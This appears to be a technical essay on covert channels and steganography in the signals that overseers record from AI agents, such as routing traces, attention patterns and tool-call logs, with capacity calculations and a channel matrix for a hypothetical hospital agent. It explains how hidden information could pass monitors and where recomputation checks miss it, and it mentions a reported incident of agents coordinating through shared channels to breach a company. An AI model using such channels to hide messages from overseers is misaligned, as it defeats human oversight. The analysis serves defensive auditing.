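# Hidden information in monitored model signals: covert-channel analysis of expert routing, attention patterns and tool calls

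## What covert channels are and which model signals overseers record

Suppose an AI agent has five search tools that all return the same results. A monitoring program logs the tool's name at every call, and an auditor later reads the log. The auditor learns from each entry that the agent searched for something. But each entry also shows which of the five tools the agent chose, and the task doesn't determine that choice. If the choice depended on something confidential that the agent had read, anyone who saw the log and knew of the connection would learn about the confidential information, while the log would look ordinary to everyone else.

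A covert channel is a path that lets information flow where the security policy forbids it, through something that exists for another purpose. Computer scientists began studying covert channels in the operating systems of the 1970s. These channels matter for AI because overseers, the people and programs that judge what a model is doing, now record a good deal besides the model's text. They can record which parts of the network process each word, which earlier words the model draws on, and which tools it calls. Any record that can take more than one value could in principle carry information beyond its apparent meaning. An analyst can calculate an upper limit on how much hidden information a record could carry, and can try to measure how much it does carry.

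The example of the five search tools is realistic. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, provides for two servers that each offer a tool called "search". Models also tend to favour some tools over equivalent ones. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models, all since superseded, ten groups of five interchangeable tools (for weather forecasts, translation and so on), with 100 requests per group. They rotated the list so that every tool came first once. The choices were far from uniform. For geocoding, all the models they plotted concentrated on a single tool, and where no tool dominated, models tended to choose tools that appeared early in the list. The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the wording of the request, but even that left much unexplained. Because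 these preferences arose without any hidden message, a lopsided log is weak evidence of a covert channel, and an overseer who raised the alarm at every unexplained preference would raise many false alarms.

### The confinement problem

In the founding text on covert channels, *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The operating system keeps the service from opening files it has no right to open. Lampson asked whether the system could also keep the service from passing the customer's data to the service's owner. Such a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence, whereas a service that does its job badly at least leaves wrong output.

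Lampson's list of ways a service can leak data begins with the simplest. The service might remember the data until its owner calls it, or write the data to a file that the owner can read. It could also encode data in the amount on the bill, since the owner must receive a copy. Lampson estimated that a restricted form of bill would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take stronger measures. File locks can leak data too. If a system stops one program from writing a file while another reads it, each program can find out whether the other has the file open, which is enough to send a yes or no. A program can also signal by varying how much it computes, because this changes the speed of other programs on the machine. This channel is noisy because other programs also load the machine, but Lampson observed that information theory supplies encodings that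 transmit data reliably, if slowly, however small the effect, provided it is not zero.

Lampson dismissed the surest remedy, forbidding the service to call any other program, as impractical. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything the service puts into such a channel. For instance, the customer would compute the bill, and the service's owner could accept it or refuse the job, as with industrial purchase orders. To stop the service from leaking information through its load on the machine, the operating system would have to make the service's activity match a pattern the customer specified, by slowing it down or generating spurious disk traffic. Where this was too inefficient, he would accept some leakage and bound the channel's capacity.

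Ordinary access rules do not prevent covert channels. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls finishing a mathematical proof that an operating system kernel obeyed the Bell-LaPadula model, a formal rule about who may read and write what at which level of secrecy. The kernel's designer then explained how a process at a high level could signal to one at a lower level by using up the disk quota. The proof was sound, but models of access control did not account for such channels. Millen also reports that people wondered for years whether anyone had exploited a covert channel outside a laboratory, until Bob Morris, a former government cryptographer, answered yes at a workshop.

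### Storage channels, timing channels, side channels and steganography

In a storage channel, the sender changes a value that the receiver later reads, such as the disk quota or a log of tool names. In a timing channel, the sender conveys the message through when something happens or how long it takes, as with the load on Lampson's machine. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, keeps this distinction for consistency with official criteria but acknowledges that theory offers no fundamental one. A log of tool calls with timestamps provides both kinds of channel, since the names are stored values and the gaps between calls are times. An analyst who counts only the names will therefore underestimate how much information the log can carry.

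The meaning of "covert" has shifted since 1973. Lampson kept the word for effects like the load on the system, and counted the bill as a "legitimate" channel. Millen notes that people now call both storage and timing channels covert, and treat Lampson's legitimate channels as cases of information hiding. Covert channels and information hiding differ in what the policy permits. A covert channel uses a shared resource to connect two parties that the policy forbids to communicate at all. In information hiding, more commonly called steganography, the parties may communicate but a censor restricts the content, so they hide forbidden information inside permitted messages.

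This distinction sorts model signals fairly well. An agent's written answer is permitted communication, so a message hidden in its choice of words would be steganography. A record of the network's internal workings is not meant to communicate for the agent, so information that escaped through it would use a covert channel. Tool calls can involve both, since the text of a search query is permitted communication but the choice among five equivalent search tools is not meant to convey anything. The distinction affects the defence because an operator can remove four of the five equivalent tools without losing any function, but cannot remove the agent's choice of words and still have a useful agent.

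Steganography is also harder to define in a language model than in a photograph. The classical definition calls a signal steganographic if it contains hidden information and an observer cannot tell it from innocent samples. This requires samples known to be innocent. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this is circular for a model's written reasoning, since one would have to recognise the innocent samples first. They propose judging a text by its effects instead. If it helps one agent with a task much more than it helps an equally able agent who lacks the key, it contains something that only the first can decode.

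A side channel is leakage that no sender intends. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an example with chatbots. The connection between user and chatbot is encrypted, but an eavesdropper can still see the size and timing of the packets that carry the answer. Classifiers trained on packet size and timing could pick out conversations on a chosen topic, and for most of the models tested they scored above 98% on a measure where 100% is perfect. A deliberate sender could use the same physical path, so a finding that information leaks through it by accident also shows that a covert channel could carry that information.

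### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, because one yes-or-no question settles how it fell. A choice among four equally likely options has two bits, because two such questions settle it. In general $n$ equally likely options have $\log_2 n$ bits, which gives the five search tools about 2.32 bits per call. Unequal odds lower the figure. The formula is

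$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of option $x$. A coin that comes up heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since anyone who bets on heads will usually be right. An agent that calls its favourite search tool 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time has 1.77 bits per call.

Entropy by itself is not leakage. For that one needs a second variable, the thing that should stay secret, and the mutual information between the two: the number of bits that observing one reveals, on average, about the other. Written out,

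$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

the uncertainty about $X$ before seeing $Y$, less the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Say somebody picks one of four doors at random, two on the left of a corridor and two on the right, and a witness sees only which side. Before the witness speaks there are two bits of uncertainty about the door, and afterwards there is one, so the report carries one bit. Now take an agent that flips a fair coin to decide between two search tools. Its log has a full bit of entropy per call and reveals nothing whatever about the user's files, because the coin has nothing to do with the files. The mutual information is zero. A log in which the choice depended on the files could show exactly the same frequencies. Counting how often each tool appears therefore cannot tell the two logs apart.

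Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably, in bits per use or per second. Mathematically it is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs could achieve,

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Without noise, the capacity is $\log_2$ of the number of distinct outputs that can occur. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) states that in the deterministic case, one only has to enumerate these outputs. A coin whose result the receiver sees correctly has a capacity of one bit per flip, and a four-way choice has two. If the record of the coin is wrong one time in ten, at random, the capacity falls to $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits per flip. This illustrates Lampson's remark about faint effects, since the noise nearly halves the rate but does not stop the flow.

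For the five search tools, the capacity is 2.32 bits per call, whatever the agent's habits, so twenty calls could carry up to 46 bits. But a sender would have to use all five tools equally often to send that much, and an overseer who knew the agent's usual 60% preference for one tool might notice the change. If the sender kept to the usual frequencies, twenty calls could carry at most 35 bits. Both figures are upper bounds, so an analysis also needs measurements to determine whether the agent is sending any hidden information.

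How much 46 bits matters depends on the secret. In Millen's example, a 512-bit encryption key leaked at one bit per second would stay secret for less than nine minutes. Leaking the same key through the choice of search tool would take about 221 calls. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) restates Lampson's problem for AI agents and argues that a bound on leaked bits need not be a bound on harm. Nothing makes an ordinary program pick the most damaging fact in a file over any other fragment, but an agent that can reason might do so. If the sender and receiver both understand, without discussing it, which fact is worth passing on, a single bit can convey whether a person has a certain diagnosis. The argument seems sound, though it has no experiment behind it. It doesn't change the capacity calculations, but it means that a low capacity is not enough to show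 that a leak would do little harm.

### Expert routing, attention patterns and tool calls

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. A model handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a small network called the router, which selects the experts that process each token. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *RouteScan*. The router takes the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer and computes a score for every expert. It keeps the few experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to add up the chosen experts' outputs. The other experts are not run for that token, so the model can be very large without being correspondingly slow. The choice of experts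 is called expert routing, and a record of it for each token at each layer is a routing trace. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) describe two common additions in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*. Random noise added to the scores before selection keeps the router from settling early on a few experts, and a penalty during training discourages uneven use of the experts. The penalty is meant to improve efficiency, but a choice also has the most entropy when every option is used equally often.

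Attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Each layer has several attention heads. At each head, the model scores every earlier token against the current one and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then passes on a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens, so a token with a weight of 0.4 supplies 40% of the average. The whole set of weights is called the attention pattern. Because it contains one number for every head and every earlier token, overseers usually condense it. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) use a "focus score", which is the weight on the user's instruction divided by the combined weight on the instruction and on the data the agent is reading. With 0.3 on the instruction and 0.1 on the data, the score is 0.75. Optimised attention code does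 not return the weights, so recording them requires an unoptimised version, which the experiments in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) used.

A tool call is a request that outside software do something. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, a call consists of an identifier, the name of the tool and an input. In the example there, the tool is get_weather and the input gives San Francisco as the location and Celsius as the unit. The developer's software, not the model, runs the matching code and sends back the result with the same identifier, so that the model can match the result to the request. Tool calls differ from the other two signals in that the model writes them, as it writes its answers. Routing and attention are by-products of computing the next token. It is not obvious that a model could vary them on purpose, and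 an overseer should not assume either way.

### Why overseers read these signals

The model's written reasoning is the obvious signal to monitor, and for now that works. OpenAI finds its models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but says this may break down in future. Overseers therefore want signals that do not depend on the model writing down what it is doing. Tool calls are the natural first choice because they are the agent's actions, and the Model Context Protocol's specification recommends that client software log them for audit.

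Researchers study attention patterns as a way to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Attention Tracker, a detector that Hung and colleagues proposed in 2025, relies on the observation that a successful injection pulls attention away from the user's instruction, which lowers the focus score. It needs no second run of the model and no list of known attacks. *AlignSentinel* (2026) trains a classifier on attention maps for a similar purpose. But the signal is less reliable than the early results suggested. When Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks, it did about as well as chance for most of the model families. They attributed this to the long, structured tool outputs that agents have to read. They tested only 51 cases on five fairly small models, but a classifier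 they trained on other data also generalized poorly to AgentDojo.

Lv and colleagues wanted to use expert routing to let a regulator check for harmful requests while keeping users' prompts private. They counted the processor threads that each expert used while the model read a prompt, which tracks how many tokens went to that expert. They then trained a detector on the counts. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the detector would rank the harmful one higher more than 91% of the time, even for kinds of harm absent from its training data. They tried to reconstruct full prompts from the counts but failed.

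Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to reconstruct text from full routing traces, which record the experts selected for each token. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. This is compatible with the result from Lv and colleagues, who used only totals for a whole prompt. An organisation that shares full traces is therefore sharing something close to the text itself, even if it believes they are harmless technical data.

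A routing trace or tool log has to vary to be useful to an overseer, and that variation also gives it capacity to carry hidden information. Better engineering will not remove this tension, so it is sensible to measure the capacity. Security engineers have an established procedure, which Gligor's guide follows chapter by chapter: identify the channels, estimate their capacity, handle them (by closing them, slowing them down or auditing their use) and test. With a trained model, some of the testing has to come before the handling, because no specification describes what the network will do. Before starting, the analyst also needs a policy that states who must not learn what. Without one, the analyst has no basis for treating the model's use of the five search tools as a covert channel.

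## Stating who sends, who receives and what the overseer already knows

Suppose the agent with five search tools works in a hospital and reads patients' files, and an outside contractor maintains its log. A tool choice that depends on a diagnosis breaks no rule if the contractor is allowed to see diagnoses, but it makes the log a covert channel if the contractor is not. Gligor makes this point with two policies for one operating system. The strict policy forbids two programs from exchanging anything in either direction, while the looser one lets the less secret program send messages to the more secret one. A path in that direction is a covert channel under the strict policy and ordinary communication under the looser one.

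An analyst cannot tell whether a signal could hide information without first specifying the sender, the secret, the receiver and what the overseer already knows. Automatic searches that ignore how a system applies its policy produce mostly false alarms. One such search of Honeywell's SCOMP system found 68 suspicious flows, of which 14 caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false. Gligor accepts a potential channel as real only when the analyst can describe a scenario in which a sender alters a value and a receiver uses it.

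### Hidden information as a conditional quantity

Let $S$ be the secret, $R$ the recorded signal, and $K$ everything the observer knows before reading the signal. The observer may be the overseer or anyone else who gets to see the record. The hidden information is the conditional mutual information

$$I(S;R \mid K) = H(S \mid K) - H(S \mid K, R).$$

This is ordinary mutual information, calculated for someone who already knows $K$. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely diagnoses, which is two bits of uncertainty. The contractor knows which clinic the patient attends, and only two of the diagnoses are consistent with that clinic. That leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the log can add at most one bit, even if the tool names could distinguish all four diagnoses. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) uses the same measure for ordinary programs, with the program's public input as $K$.

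Knowing more can also raise the measured leak. *NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025), which presents a tool for measuring leaks in software, gives a small program as an example. The program takes a public number and a secret number. If the public number is divisible by four, it returns the remainder of the secret number after division by four. Otherwise it returns the remainder of the public number. Someone who knows the public number learns two bits in a quarter of the runs and nothing in the rest, an average of 0.5 bits. Someone who doesn't know it usually can't tell which number the result came from, and learns about 0.2 bits on average. (The paper prints 0.0013 for this last figure, but the formula gives about 0.2 if all inputs are equally likely.) An overseer who lacks context that the receiver has can therefore measure a smaller leak than the receiver gets, so the analyst has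 to calculate the leak separately for each reader.

Mutual information has two weaknesses. It is an average, as *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) warns, so a signal that gave away an entire 40-bit password once in a thousand runs, and nothing otherwise, would score only 0.04 bits per run. Where a single disclosure would be serious, min-entropy leakage is an alternative, based on how much the signal improves the observer's chance of guessing the secret. Mutual information also counts any correlation, whatever its cause. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, distinguishes information that flows from information that two parties merely share. Two agents that have read the same memo may make similar tool calls without communicating. If the memo explains the whole similarity, including the memo in $K$ removes the correlation from the measured value.

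### Why routing and attention add nothing for someone who can recompute them

With fixed weights, the text a model has processed determines every router score and every attention score, and with them the routing trace and the attention pattern. Nuriyev and Kulp accordingly treat the trace as a deterministic function of the text, up to floating-point error. Write $X$ for the complete input, including the tokens the model has generated so far, and $R = f(X)$ for the trace. A person who holds $X$ and the weights can compute $R$ before opening the log. The general rule, which *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) uses in its own derivation, is that the result of a function has zero entropy given its arguments. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also write it as the uncertainty about the signal:

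$$I(S;R \mid K) = H(R \mid K) - H(R \mid K, S) = 0 - 0 = 0.$$

An overseer who has the full text learns nothing more from the trace about any secret, including one they have never heard of, because everything in the trace follows from the text. The model therefore cannot use the trace to hide a message that is not already in the text, but the text may still hide something.

The zero applies only to a reader who already has the text. For someone who sees the trace but not the text, $K$ doesn't contain $X$, and the trace can be highly informative. Even for an overseer who has the text, a routing trace might make a harmful request easier to spot without adding any bits. Similarly, Anwar and colleagues point out that encrypting a text may preserve all its information while making it far harder to use, which is why their steganographic gap compares what different readers can do with a message.

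The argument has three premises: the overseer has the complete input, runs the same weights, and gets the same arithmetic. All three can fail.

A complete input may include more than one conversation, because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. In the tests reported in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), the content of neighbouring requests never affected a model's results, though their number often did. But some mixture-of-experts models use expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks its tokens from the whole batch. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* that one user's request can change the routing of another's under this design. The complete input is then the whole batch, and an overseer who saved only one conversation could not explain the trace.

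The overseer's copy of the weights may also differ slightly from the one being run. Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory, and doing this on different machines can produce slightly different files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found that a verifier who must allow for these differences can miss tampering that affects less than 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights, depending on how many kinds of machine could have produced the file. One compiler setting removed the differences on the platforms tested, but as of September 2026 it was not the default in llama.cpp, the software studied. Checking a sample doesn't solve the problem, since a verifier who recomputes 1% of the file has a 1% chance of finding a single altered part. Swapping in a different version of the whole model is much easier to catch. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's output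 with that of a trusted copy using the same random seed, and it detected four-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. This may change which expert is chosen when two score almost equally. But Cankaya got identical results to the last bit, including on three mixture-of-experts models with very long inputs, by keeping the hardware type, software, weights, batch size and division of work among chips the same. The exceptions were some quantised models whose code adds numbers in an unpredictable order. An overseer who doesn't know these settings is left slightly uncertain about $R$, and a dishonest record could go undetected within that uncertainty.

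### Three possible senders

The running model can act only through the text and tool calls it produces. To steer its own routing on purpose, it would have to write different words, and those words would be in the transcript.

Training determines what the signal means, because it sets the function $f$ that turns an input into a trace. A trained model may route a prompt differently depending on a secret in it, even if the answer stays the same and nobody intended this. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a case under expert-choice routing. Models learn by predicting the next token, but here later tokens compete with earlier ones for the same experts, so a token's routing depends partly on what comes after it. In a model with nine such layers, where each token used two of sixteen experts on average, the routing could carry more than 50 bits per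 token about the text to come. When the experts in a two-billion-parameter model chose tokens within short stretches of 512, its training error fell abnormally. Shuffling the tokens beforehand, which took the later tokens out of their context, removed the effect. The model had apparently learned to use this channel. Doing so directly improved next-token prediction, which is what training rewards, so the case doesn't show that training would also produce a channel to an outside reader.

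The serving software runs the model and writes the log, so it can alter the record. It could enter an expert that never ran, or replace the token that the model's sampling procedure would have chosen. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who controls the server and hides the model's weights in ordinary answers. They rerun the model and flag tokens that it was unlikely to have produced, which they estimate would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. They note that the method gives no protection against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. Any recomputation check has the same limit. It can catch tampering by the serving software, because an altered record differs from what the weights produce, but it misses anything hidden by the running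 model or by training, because a faithful rerun reproduces that too.

Even against serving software, a check may establish less than it appears to. In the scheme of *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider computes the cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the recorded data. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record since, but the client still has to recompute the numbers to find out whether they were right. Rinberg and colleagues add that matching internal signals do not prove that the model wrote the text. A dishonest server could supply any text, run the model over it and record the genuine signals, and the routing trace would pass the check.

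### Who can receive the message

The useful receivers to analyse are those who are not entitled to the secret but can see some trace of it. This excludes an engineer who is already allowed to read every prompt. Gligor likewise leaves out channels that only trusted administrators could exploit, reasoning that they have easier ways to disclose secrets.

Another agent is the obvious candidate for the receiver when several agents share a log or workspace. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A second agent may have read files that the overseer has not, so its $K$ can include relevant information that the overseer lacks. If it also replies, the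 correlation between the two agents reflects traffic in both directions. For channels with feedback, *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recommends a different quantity, directed information, which accounts for cause and effect between the channel's input and output.

A later run of the same model has the same weights, so both runs share any association that training has created between secrets and signals, and they need no prior agreement. But the later run can receive only what a memory file, log or saved conversation brings back into its input. If nobody ever feeds the routing trace to a model, the analyst can rule out a later run as a receiver of that signal.

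Outsiders usually see much less. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, assume an adversary who cannot read what passes between the agent and the model but can observe the effects of some tool calls. A web search, for instance, may show up in a site's visitor statistics. For such a reader, the analyst should take $R$ to be whatever reaches the outside world, rather than the log.

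### A secret prompt, a missing text and a random choice

A system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions and is normally hidden from users, might contain one of sixteen equally likely discount codes, a secret of four bits. For an overseer who holds the whole prompt, the remaining uncertainty $H(S \mid K)$ is zero, so no signal can reveal anything more about the code. A user who sees only the conversation and the names of the tools called may learn up to four bits from those names. A result of zero for the overseer therefore doesn't show that the log is safe to publish. An auditor who receives transcripts with the system prompt blacked out is closer to the user's position, and a full routing trace might reveal part of what the operator blacked out.

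An overseer might see routing but no text, as with a regulator who wants to respect users' privacy. Even deterministic routing can reveal the text to this overseer. Nuriyev and Kulp reconstructed most of a text from full traces, and still recovered 63.1% of the tokens when they looked at each token's experts separately. If the policy forbids the regulator to read prompts, this is a side-channel leak with no sender. The regulator would also struggle to detect a dishonest server, because it can't recompute the routing without the input.

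A tool choice sampled at random is different because the text does not determine it. The model produces a probability for each option, and a sampler chooses one using a pseudorandom number, which the software computes from a starting value called the seed. In one common method that Rinberg and colleagues describe, the sampler lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the option whose range contains the number. For example, if the choice of search tool is a single draw, with 60% for the favourite and 10% for each of the others, the favourite covers the range from 0 to 0.6. The number 0.65 falls in the next range, so the agent calls that tool instead.

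An overseer who has the input, the weights and the seed can predict that choice, so the log adds zero bits. Without the seed, 1.77 bits of uncertainty remain per call, and dishonest serving software could encode a message in its choices while keeping their usual frequencies. Recording the seed for the overseer removes that uncertainty.

It does not help when the model's own choices depend on the confidential information. Suppose the agent has two tools, and calls one of them 60% of the time when the answer to a confidential yes-or-no question is yes, and 40% of the time when the answer is no. If both answers are equally likely, an outsider who reads the log learns about 0.03 bits from one call, even though the sampling is honest. The overseer with the seed still learns zero bits from the call.

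### Noninterference, the ideal of zero flow

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined what it would take for no information to flow at all. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. The test is to take a sequence of commands, strike out every command from the first group, and run the system again from the start. In Gligor's notation,

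$$Y(w) = Y(w/X),$$

where $w$ is a sequence of inputs that ends with one from user $Y$, $w/X$ is the same sequence without user $X$'s inputs, and $Y(\cdot)$ is the output that $Y$ receives at the end. The equation has to hold for every such sequence, so it also rules out effects that appear only after a delay. *Quantitative Information Flow* treats noninterference as the special case in which the measured flow is zero.

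For the hospital's agent, the equivalent test is to swap one patient's file for another's, keep everything else the same, including the seed, and see whether the contractor's view changes. One changed entry shows interference, but the test can't prove there is none, because a file that hasn't been tried might still change the view. Goguen and Meseguer also left out conclusions that people draw from information they are allowed to have. If the contractor can work out a diagnosis from permitted appointment times, noninterference doesn't cover that inference, and those times belong in $K$ in the formula.

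Very few useful systems meet the standard. A password checker, for example, has to reject wrong guesses, and each rejection rules out one possibility. With a random four-digit PIN, the answer to a first guess reveals about 0.0015 bits on average. Blackwell and colleagues mention password checkers as a case where a small leak may be tolerable.

Costa and colleagues conclude that noninterference would be too restrictive for agents, whose job is to act on what they read. Once an agent had called a tool that might read confidential data, such as a private calendar, it could no longer call any tool that might write something the public can see. Their system, FIDES, provides a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy. It stops the agent from copying confidential data into a public output, but someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may still infer something from the agent's decisions, such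 as its choice of search tool.

FIDES can limit some flows instead of forbidding them. It labels data by type as well as by secrecy, so a policy can let through a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit, and hold back free text, which has no fixed limit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests going further and labeling each output with an estimate of how much it reveals about the data behind it.

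Gregory and colleagues simulated a strict rule under which nothing ever loses its label. An agent that touches sensitive data counts as sensitive from then on, and so does any agent it passes the data to. They measured the share of tool calls that fell under the sensitive label across thousands of artificial tasks. With 4 sensitive calls out of 20, routing everything through a central agent raised that share by about five percentage points over direct connections. The label spread even with ideal connections, so they conclude that better design cannot entirely prevent the problem and that operators will need some way to release information. The simulation contains no language model and assumes that every label spreads in full, so its results show the effect of a very cautious rule rather than what would happen in a typical product. A workable policy for the hospital would probably let the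 contractor see that the agent searched, but limit how many bits the log may reveal about any diagnosis.

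## Listing every place where information could pass

Once the hospital has decided that the contractor may not learn diagnoses, an analyst must list every way a diagnosis could reach the contractor. An informal search tends to find only the channels the analyst already had in mind. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) proposed a more systematic approach. The analyst makes a table of every value that two programs share, and marks which operations change each value and which reveal it.

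### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's example is a small file system. The analyst first lists the shared resources and splits each into attributes, because two programs may see different aspects of the same resource. One may be able to find out only whether a file is locked, while another sees only its size. Each attribute gets a row in a table, and each operation a program can perform, such as reading, writing or locking a file, gets a column.

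The analyst then goes through the description of each operation and marks R for each attribute the operation reads and M for each one it modifies. An operation counts as reading anything its outcome depends on, even if it never displays the value. For example, a program can write to a file only if it has first locked that file, so the column for writing gets an R for the lock and for the lock's owner, and an M for the file's contents.

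The next step is to follow indirect flows. Suppose that logging in reads the password file and updates a record of the active user, and that a second operation reads this record. The second operation never touches the password file, but it could reveal something about a password if the record depends on one. So the analyst adds an R for the password file to the second operation's column, and continues in this way until no new marks appear. (Mathematicians call this a transitive closure.)

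Finally, the analyst looks for rows with both an M and an R. Kemmerer gives four conditions for a storage channel: the sender and receiver both have access to the attribute, the sender can make it change, the receiver can detect the change, and the two have some way to start communicating and stay synchronized. For a timing channel, they also need a clock, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver waits. The analyst discards a row if the policy already lets the two parties communicate, or if a program could detect only its own changes.

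Gligor describes each remaining channel as a variable and two sets of operations, those that alter the variable and those that view it. With the five search tools, the variable is the tool name in the log. The agent alters it by calling a tool, and the contractor views it by opening the log. In most UNIX systems, about ten to forty operations could alter or view a typical channel variable, so blocking one would rarely close the channel.

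### A matrix for the hospital's agent

For an agent, a table with one column per party is simpler than a table with one column per operation. Suppose one company runs all five search tools, and the policy forbids both this company and the contractor to learn a patient's diagnosis. The contractor's log follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software. Such a log normally contains the tool's name, an identifier for the call and the type of any error. It omits arguments and results unless the operator opts in, because they may be sensitive. Suppose the log also records the time of each call and the length of the agent's output. The overseer needs no column, because it can see every signal and is allowed to know the diagnosis.

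| Signal | Model | Serving software | Search company | Contractor | Workable channel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert selections | M, through its text | M | | | No, neither outsider sees them |
| Attention summaries | M, through its text | M | | | No, neither outsider sees them |
| Tool name | M | M | R | R | Yes |
| Arguments | M | M | R | | Yes, to the company |
| Call order | M | M | R | R | If the task allows several orders |
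| Number of calls | M | M | R | R | Yes |
| Omitted call | M | M | R | R | If the reader expects the call |
| Output length | M | M | | R | Yes, to the contractor |
| Call times | M | M | M, R | R | Yes, with noise |
| Error states | M | M | M, R | R | If the agent can cause or avoid the error |

Some of these rows stand for more than one variable. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists sixteen ways an agent's outgoing messages could carry hidden data, nine of them in the text alone. Most of those nine would fit into the single row for arguments. A message hidden in a search query would be steganography, but it belongs in the table because a diagnosis could still get out that way.

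The step for indirect flows has a modern counterpart in FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues. For each tool, FIDES lists the stored variables the tool may read and those it may write. Whatever the tool writes gets a label at least as strict as the labels on everything it may have read. If one tool copies part of a confidential patient file into a note and a second tool reads the note, FIDES treats the second tool's result as confidential too.

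This works for ordinary tools but is imprecise for the model itself. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, nobody can yet track labels precisely through a language model, so an analyst has to assume that its output depends on everything in its input. Once the hospital's agent has read a patient's file, every row that the model can alter might depend on the diagnosis. Following indirect flows removes none of the ten rows, so the analyst can shorten the list only by asking who can read each signal and whether anyone could use it.

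### Potential and real channels

By Gligor's standard, a row with an M and an R is only a potential channel until somebody can describe a workable use for it. The guide's example is Secure Xenix, a version of UNIX that keeps a table of open files. A program can signal by filling the table, because another program's attempt to open a file will then fail. Starting a copy of a running program also alters the table, but it only raises a counter and takes up no new entry, so it can't send a signal this way. Whether an operation can send a signal also depends on the state of the system. For example, creating a file uses up one of a limited number of file records only if the file doesn't exist yet.

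Several rows in the agent's matrix depend on similar conditions. The contractor can learn something from an omitted call only if the contractor knew that a call was due. A missing search stands out if the agent normally searches once per patient, but reveals little if the agent decides when to search. The order of calls can carry information only where the task doesn't fix it. Errors are useful to a sender who can cause or avoid them, but errors from the search company's outages are noise. Kemmerer's requirement that the two parties stay synchronized rules out almost nothing here, because the log's timestamps already put every entry in order.

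*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how reliable such signals would be. It tested how well a website could infer which of four topics a web-browsing agent was working on from six aspects of the agent's behaviour: whether a request arrives, which page it asks for, the number of requests, their order, their timing and the amount of data fetched. Among the trials that produced a signal, the inference was right 93.8% of the time from the choice of page and 58.6% of the time from timing, compared with 25% for guessing. The agents were not trying to send anything, so these are side channels in the sense used here, although the website had arranged the options. The results suggest that an analyst should take tool names more seriously than call times, but not dismiss call times.

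Judging a channel unworkable is risky because the judgment depends on the analyst's imagination. Van Vleck (1990), in *Timing Channels*, recalls telling a colleague at Honeywell in about 1976 that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later the colleague, Bob Mullen, demonstrated two processes on the Multics operating system that communicated through one. Whatever someone typed into the first appeared at the second a few seconds later. It is safer to remove a row only for a structural reason, such as that no forbidden reader can see the signal. A row that merely looks impractical should stay on the list as a potential channel, with the reason for doubt noted beside it.

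### How the serving software restores rows

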